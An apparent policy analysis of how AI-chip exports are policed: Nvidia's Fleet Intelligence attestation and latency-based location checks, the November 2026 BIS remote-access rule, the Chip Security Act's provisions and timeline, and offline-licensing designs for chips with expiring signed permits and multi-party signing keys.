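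Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that nobody edited the report after Nvidia produced it. But if an operator fed the system false data about its H100s, the signed report would repeat that data.

### Estimating a chip's location

Nvidia has published much less about how it verifies location. Its post on the general release explains attestation in detail but gives no method for locating a chip. The compute zone on the dashboard is only the operator's label. The release notes mention location fields for machines and compute zones but don't explain how the service fills them in.

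The best public description comes from a December 2025 Reuters report, relayed in PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The service would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as locating a computer by its internet address.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes one millisecond for the round trip, it must have come from within 100 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner could add delay but couldn't remove any. This timing check works only with attestation that the reply comes from the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place.

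Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this kind of measurement is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the water in Johor. The article also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

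### Revoking a chip's certificate

If Nvidia believed someone had smuggled a chip, it could revoke the chip's attestation certificate. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows that the company runs an OCSP service, which lets anyone checking a certificate see whether its issuer has revoked it. Later checks that consulted this service should fail, even if nobody had altered the chip or its firmware.

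This would mainly affect confidential computing, where customers keep their data encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. In Nvidia's instructions for one such system, a program called Trustee holds the secrets and by default uses NRAS to evaluate the chip before releasing them. If a hospital rented a GPU with a revoked certificate, Trustee should withhold the key, and the hospital's confidential job couldn't read its data.

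Some other companies' checks also depend on Nvidia. Intel offers an attestation service that passes evidence from Nvidia GPUs to NRAS and issues no proof if NRAS is unavailable. A revocation could therefore affect customers who never deal with Nvidia directly, but so could an ordinary fault at NRAS.

Programs that don't request attestation should keep running after a revocation. Nvidia's documentation doesn't say this outright, but it follows from how attestation works. The result goes to whoever requested the check, and an ordinary CUDA program doesn't request one. A100s and H100s already run under Fleet Intelligence without attestation, and GPUs at isolated sites compute without contacting Nvidia. A laboratory training its own model on bare metal could ignore the revocation.

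The harm from a revocation would therefore depend on the owner's business. A neocloud that sells confidential computing to banks might lose those customers within days. A smuggler's customer might not notice until it tried to resell the chip to a buyer who ran an attestation check before paying. There is no public record of Nvidia revoking a certificate to punish an owner.

### From preview to requirement

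Nvidia first presented the service as a way to save power and find failing parts. In December 2025 Nvidia called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and denied, as it had in the H20 dispute, that its GPUs had kill switches. At the time the service was called GPU Health, and Nvidia's product page already advertised attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that an optional tool might do little against smugglers.

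The general release followed in May 2026. Early users included Lambda and IREN, an Australian company that rents out GPUs. Nvidia still promoted the service mainly as a way to keep GPUs healthy.

On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. An operator could still refuse and go without partner status. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "non-US Neocloud providers", saying that the tool would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

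Three events in November increased the pressure on Nvidia. One was a crisis over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of shipping restricted chips to China. *The New York Times* had already reported in October 2025 that officials were looking into Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion.

The change came when the controversy reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes news reports of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of a company under investigation for smuggling GPUs. Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign, then reinstated him 11 days later. In between, on 17 November, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

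BIS also released its new rule on remote access to AI chips in the middle of that month. Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, three days after Nvidia's announcement, and could cite the announcement if senators asked what Nvidia was doing about smuggling.

These events probably explain the timing and breadth of the announcement better than they explain the policy itself. Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers in July, and Bloomberg's report about cloud partners came out before Huang resigned and BIS released its rule. Nvidia was already tightening its checks in South East Asia, where officials suspected most of the diversion took place. The November events gave it reasons to extend those checks to the rest of the world and to announce it.

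### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closed much of this gap. A company now needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, or transfer one abroad, if it knows the chip will go to a data centre providing a "significant" volume of computing to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial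 recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 has about 36,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked sites.

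The rule explicitly covers some chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule provides no way to switch off installed chips. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, considers some of BIS's claims about arrangements that predate the rule contestable.

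Nvidia's own limit had been looser. On 3 November, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Under that cap, a partner with 20,000 H100s could have rented out 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, about 13 times the threshold BIS announced less than two weeks later.

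A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Within days, Nvidia halted server shipments to South East Asia.

Fleet Intelligence can provide evidence that a chip is still in Malaysia, but a Chinese company can use the chip remotely. An operator has to identify its tenants and their parent companies from contracts, payments and company records. Nvidia says it is implementing the remote-access rules worldwide, but it hasn't explained how it will check who an operator's tenants are.

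### How many chips the service covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. It has given no total for comparison, but Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He appears to have counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the figure is equivalent to about 3 million chips. The number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would be about 3% of that. Its share of all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs must be smaller, because that total also includes older generations and another year of sales.

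Nvidia said in May that it had drawn on lessons from running "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs for DGX Cloud, which is more than its customers had enrolled six months later.

The requirement could quickly raise the number of GPUs covered. Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, expects to deploy 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). A few companies of that size would more than double the coverage. Nvidia has chosen to cover non-US neoclouds, but there is no public count of all their GPUs, so it is impossible to say how close it is to covering them all.

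Even full coverage of that group would leave out large parts of the market. The announcement doesn't mention universities, governments, ordinary companies or American clouds with data centres abroad. A smuggler could set up a type of company that Nvidia doesn't require to enrol.

### What Nvidia has not said about enforcement

Nvidia's announcement devotes only a few sentences to Fleet Intelligence and leaves most of the practical questions open.

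| Question | Nvidia's announcement | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When does the duty start? | Gives no date | None |
| Which chips does it cover? | Names no generations and doesn't mention chips already sold | Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Which contract carries the duty? | Doesn't say | Bloomberg reported it as a condition of partner status in South East Asia |
| What happens to an operator that refuses? | Doesn't say | In South East Asia, no official partner status |
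| What happens if a chip goes missing? | Doesn't say | Nvidia can visit the site |
| Does BIS receive the data? | Customers can use the tool for BIS audits | None on sharing outside audits |

It is also unclear which companies count as "non-US". IREN has its headquarters in Australia but runs many of its GPUs in North America, while an American neocloud could run a data centre in Malaysia. If the test is the company's headquarters, the requirement would cover IREN's chips in Texas and miss the American company's chips in Malaysia.

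Voltgrid News describes enrolment as a condition of buying, which is the most natural reading of "require", though Nvidia hasn't published such a contract term. Nvidia would have trouble imposing enrolment on past sales, because most operators already own their chips and can decline unless an earlier agreement lets Nvidia add conditions. But Nvidia could refuse the next order until an operator has enrolled its whole fleet. Aolani, with 22,000 GPUs still to come, would have good reason to enrol the ones it already has. A neocloud that didn't plan to buy more could refuse and keep renting out its machines.

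Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that new checks would slow business with honest buyers who had already passed screening.

Nvidia would find it hard to tell smuggled chips from broken ones. A smuggler has no reason to run the agent, so Nvidia would normally notice only that a chip had stopped reporting, which also happens when a GPU fails. If GPUs last two to five years before needing repair, as industry sources told Reuters, an ageing fleet of 10,000 would have roughly 5 to 14 failures a day. A dishonest operator could sell a few chips at a time and report them as broken, unless Nvidia asked to see the broken chips.

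American law forbids Nvidia to service a chip that it knows was exported illegally. If Fleet Intelligence produced strong evidence that a chip had been smuggled, Nvidia could have to refuse repairs that it might otherwise have unknowingly provided. The chip would still run until it needed repair.

Nvidia says it will also continue its "post-shipment verifications", visits to customers' sites to confirm that products are still where they are allowed to be. An inspector can find chips that nobody enrolled and compare the serial numbers in the racks with the operator's inventory. For Blackwell chips, a fresh attestation would also expose a rack of fake or empty servers. Between visits, the agent can alert Nvidia to a chip that has stopped reporting. Nvidia hasn't published how many sites it visits, how it chooses them or whether it warns operators in advance.

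## Proposals for a remote off-switch: the Chip Security Act and offline licensing

Nvidia can change or drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass within weeks, would legally require checks on exported AI chips. It would help American officials find smuggled chips, but it would not require anyone to build a way to stop those chips from running. Offline licensing, which researchers have proposed but no vendor is known to have adopted, would do this by letting a chip run only while it holds an unexpired, signed permit for a set amount of work.

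### Which chips the Act covers

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Act in May 2025 and has revised it several times. On 28 June 2026 he offered a new version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can check whether anyone has illegally diverted them to China or another country under an American arms embargo.

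The Act covers chips, and computers containing them, that already fall under the main American export controls on AI hardware, but only if they were designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors and network switches. It would probably also exempt GeForce cards, including the RTX 5090s that people are putting into AI servers, because Nvidia sells them for gaming and forbids the use of their drivers in data centres.

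The destination can be any foreign country, including an American ally. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling. For example, it could require little of a Microsoft data centre in Ireland and much more of a new neocloud in Malaysia.

The main requirement would not apply to most chips that are already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. American export rules count a change of end user or end use as a transfer. An H100 that stays in the same Malaysian data centre, with the same owner doing the same work, would therefore not need a mechanism unless the owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect.

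Commerce's enforcement powers seem to extend further back, to chips sold before the Act. The department could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", with no cut-off date, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. But its power to demand information from companies applies to chips "being exported", which suggests that it would have to find older chips largely by its existing means. Chips inside the United States are exempt from all of the Act's requirements.

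### Audits, certificates and location signals

A chip security mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Huizenga's text lists four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be
- regular certificates from a company with American headquarters, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
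- any other method that Commerce thinks can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The certificates suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad. To rely on one, a company must control the chips continuously, including their repair and disposal. A server maker that gives up control of its machines when it sells them couldn't honestly sign one.

Audits and certificates would work for chips of any age. The location check is the only listed method that uses the chip itself, and the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for it. Fleet Intelligence could probably be the basis for this check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which already support attestation in that service.

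*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out a weakness in the audits, which the bill describes only as "periodic". An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out, or borrow missing equipment back, before they arrive. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the criticism is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

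The department would have few people to make those visits, so companies would have to do most of the checking themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten extra staff at BIS, costing $12 million up to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress.

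### When the duties would start

Commerce would have a year from enactment to issue its main rule. The dates below would apply if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June 2026 text | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | One year | 31 December 2027 |
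| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if Commerce wants them | Two years after the study | End of 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, and Commerce could act sooner. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. It also made the stronger ones compulsory if Commerce judged them appropriate, whereas under the current text Commerce "may" require them.

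The main duty also became weaker in 2026. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the duty applied only as far as it was consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress, so a department that disliked the idea could limit the duty by recommending very little.

The reporting duty changed in a similar way. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, including when there was evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty. In both versions, companies get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first.

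Breaking the rules would violate the main American export-control law, which carries fines and prison terms. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and other measures had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips, but it would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case 30 days beforehand.

### No duty to disable a chip

The Act does not require a kill switch. Under one of Huizenga's rules for interpreting it, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. If a location check showed that an H100 had moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, BIS could investigate the seller and block its future exports, but the H100 would keep working.

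This clause is narrower than a ban because it only specifies what the Act doesn't direct Commerce to do. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A future administration that wanted a kill switch would have to find the authority elsewhere in export law or argue that the Act permits what it doesn't require, and it would face a legal fight either way.

In its study of stronger mechanisms, Commerce must examine ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. For each, it must assess the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities and what it would cost an adversary to defeat the method on a large scale. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which shows old and new wording run together, contains a more drastic proposal to study "methods to modify the functionality"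 of illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 text omits that line.

### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee used an uncounted voice vote. But the bill's history, as reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a vote "by the Yeas and Nays" of 42 to 0, and *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. The recorded vote is the more reliable account. House committees often take a voice vote first and a roll call later the same day, which could explain the difference.

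The Act then became part of the fight over the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) cites reports from 14 July that senators would add three measures aimed at China to the bill. These were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of the best chips; and the Match Act, which restricts sales of the machines that make chips.

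The defence bill was in trouble for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The chip measures gained support after the Megaspeed scandal. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

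Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. He gave it on Thursday 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to the committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, describes this as his first sign of support. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had approved all three measures for the final package with only slight changes and expected to publish the package that week.

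On 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was set to be included in the 2027 defence bill but was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the package and President Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the package will probably become law. In July, though, Trump was refusing to sign any other legislation until Congress sent him a bill on voter identification. If the package fails before the new Congress meets in January, the Act's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

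The Match Act is the part of the package closest to withdrawing a vendor's support. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing certain machines already in China. The softened version would require them to get American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Is location tracking feasible?

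The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

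Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only public source for these conversations. But Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe, since the company probably would not have offered the tool for checking locations in BIS audits if it thought such checks were impossible.

The association may still have had a point about reliability, because nobody has published a test of location checks against a well-funded smuggler with skilled engineers. Calling the whole Act "infeasible" is much harder to defend, because companies could comply through audits, which Nvidia already carries out at some customers' sites.

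Foster told the magazine that he plans to go further in the new year, with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip could not connect until the licence was verified. He has not said publicly how the chip would enforce this, but researchers have worked out one way to do it.

### How offline licensing works

Kulp and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper, examined offline licensing as a way to let American companies export chips that would otherwise be too sensitive to sell. The chip needs no network connection, because an administrator can carry its permit into the building on a memory stick. The process has five steps:

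1. **Issue.** The operator asks for a permit for a particular chip. The issuer decides whether to grant it, perhaps after checking where the chip is and who is using it. It then signs a small file containing the chip's identity, the amount of work allowed and a number that makes the permit unique.
2. **Signature check.** The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its hardware or firmware, much as it checks new firmware. It also checks that the permit is for this chip and that nobody has used it before.
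3. **Metering.** The chip adds the allowance to a counter and reduces the counter as it works.
4. **Expiry.** When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops, or slows to a useless speed.
5. **Renewal.** The operator obtains another permit, ideally before the old one runs out.

Intel On Demand used the first two steps to switch on features in server processors, but its activation was permanent, whereas an offline licence runs out. Offline licensing also resembles the vGPU licence, but the chip itself does the check, so an operator can't avoid it by moving to bare metal.

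A permit that limits how much work a chip can do, rather than how long it can run, can't be extended by changing the date. An operator controls the computer around the chip and can set its clock to any date, so a chip that relied on that clock could keep running after its permit had expired. A counter inside the chip can measure work without a clock. The disadvantage is that an idle chip keeps its permit forever, so someone could store chips with full permits and use them years later.

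The counter must keep its value when the power is cut. Otherwise, a user could reset it by switching the machine off and run on one permit indefinitely. Counting every operation would be awkward, so a designer might measure something simpler, such as the time the chip's arithmetic circuits spend working.

### A 30-day permit and a one-day permit

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 at the precision common in AI training. Real programs rarely reach the peak, so assume that the chip averages 40% of it. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so in 30 days the chip performs:

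10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 operations

An issuer that wants to renew permits about once a month would allow as much work as a chip does in 30 days at 40% of its peak performance. The permit would last 15 days if the operator somehow reached 80% of the peak, and 60 days at 20%.

If the issuer refuses further renewals at a random moment in a permit's life, the chip can keep working for up to 30 days, and for 15 days on average. In a cluster of 10,000 such chips with renewals spread evenly over the month, about 333 would stop each day until all had stopped after 30 days. Before then, they could perform a total of about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the amount of training above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. A refusal might therefore come too late to stop a large training run that was nearly finished, although a run that needed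 all 10,000 chips at once would be in difficulty much sooner.

A one-day permit allows about 3.5 × 10^19 operations and cuts the average delay to 12 hours. But the issuer then has to produce a new permit for every chip every day, and the operator has to deliver it. For the 10,000 chips, that means 300,000 permits a month instead of 10,000. One memory stick could hold them all. The hard part is delivering them every day without fail, especially at an isolated site where a person has to carry them in.

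Short permits also make accidental failures more damaging. If the issuer's system failed for five days, about a sixth of the chips with 30-day permits would stop, but every chip with a one-day permit would stop within a day. The issuer could let operators replace a 30-day permit once it had ten days left, so that every chip always had at least ten days in reserve. But any such reserve also gives extra time to operators who are cut off for good reason. In this case, they could keep running for 10 to 30 days, or 20 on average.

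### Adding a licence to existing chips

In 2024 James Petrie, later the first author of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, published a minimal design for offline licensing that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update. The chip would need three features. It must accept only firmware signed by the vendor. It must block a return to older firmware, so that the operator can't reinstall a version without the licence check. It also needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power, to record which licences have been used. Based on public documentation, Petrie found that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have all three, and estimated that existing chips could support the system within a year.

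That estimate covers the engineering, but owners would still have to install the update. The protection against older firmware works only once the new version is on the chip, and an operator that already owns 20,000 unrestricted H100s has no reason to install it, especially if it bought them from a smuggler. Nvidia could tie the licence to security fixes or new chips, but an isolated operator could do without both.

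Firmware licensing would therefore work best on chips the vendor still has. Nvidia could load the new firmware at the factory, and the buyer would never have the old version. Owners of chips already in use might accept licensing in return for a benefit such as permission to buy more chips than export rules would otherwise allow. Petrie suggested a similar bargain for new sales, in which licensing would let vendors sell to customers they can't now supply.

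More than two years later, no vendor is publicly known to sell an accelerator with offline licensing, and Nvidia has argued publicly against any built-in kill switch. Phones, games consoles and servers already use the individual parts of such a system. But nobody has publicly shown that the whole system works on a large AI cluster, where one chip with an expired permit could halt thousands of others.

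### Opponents with a laboratory

Petrie acknowledged that a firmware-only design would be open to physical attack. The operator holds the chip, and a government can give engineers expensive equipment and as much time as they need. Aarne, Fist and Withers also thought today's security features need strengthening before anyone relies on them against a determined adversary.

The cost of removing the licence requirement from each chip matters more than whether a laboratory can do it once. If removal cost $1,000 a chip, it would add 4% to the price of a $25,000 H100, and a government would readily pay. If removal cost $25,000 a chip and ruined half of them, even a rich state might prefer to rent computing abroad or spend the money on its own chips. Petrie thought that physical attacks might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a reasonable hope, but it is based on an initial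 analysis, not tests.

A firmware flaw or a stolen signing key would be much worse for the issuer than a physical attack. An adversary could use the flaw on every chip at almost no cost, and a thief could use the key to issue unlimited permits. For years, a licensing system would also need to survive mistakes like the driver release that first undid Nvidia's mining limiter.

The tamper-resistant hardware that Petrie and his co-authors later proposed would help, but vendors can't install it by download, so it wouldn't help with the chips already in China.

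### Who would hold the keys

Whoever signs the permits decides which chips keep running. The vendor is the obvious candidate, because it already signs the firmware and knows each chip's identity. But it would gain a new way to pressure customers, who might fear losing their permits over a price dispute or for buying a competitor's chips. It would also have to comply if its own government ordered it to withhold permits.

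If the US government held the key itself, it would at least be clear who was responsible, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. Foreign buyers would be harder to persuade, as the H20 dispute suggests, because a German hospital or an Indian bank would depend every month on the US government's willingness to renew its license.

Several parties could share the power to issue permits. Cryptographic methods can divide a signing key among, say, five holders, so that a chip accepts a permit only if a certain number of them help sign it. The holders might be the vendor, two governments, an international body and a representative of the buyers.

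Under offline licensing, a chip stops unless people renew its permit, so requiring more signatures on the permit makes a shutdown easier, whereas requiring more approvals for an ordinary kill switch makes a shutdown harder. If all five holders must sign, any one of them can stop the chip by doing nothing. The last column below assumes that each holder has an independent 1% chance of being unreachable when a renewal is due.

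| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to forge permits | Chance of an accidental stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | About 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About 1 in 20 |

A three-of-five threshold looks like a sensible compromise, although failures are less independent in practice. For example, all five holders might use the same faulty software, or three might belong to one military alliance.

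A hostile shutdown would at least be slower than with a kill switch. An attacker who took over the issuer's computers could block every renewal but couldn't send a command to stop the chips that day. If 30-day permits had evenly spread expiry dates, about 3% of the chips would stop each day, giving the issuer time to notice and switch to a backup. This protection works only if the firmware has no command to cancel a permit early. Adding one to act faster against a smuggler would bring back most of the danger Nvidia describes.

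Other safeguards deal with mistakes and abuse by the issuer. The issuer could be required to give notice and reasons before refusing a permit, and to allow an appeal that must finish before the current permit expires. Hospitals and air-traffic systems could get longer permits. The chip could slow down for a while before it stopped, as vGPU does. An independent body could keep a public count of refusals, and outsiders could inspect the firmware's source code. A cloud provider's customers would also need protection, because refusing permits to the provider over one bad customer would stop other customers' work on the same chips.
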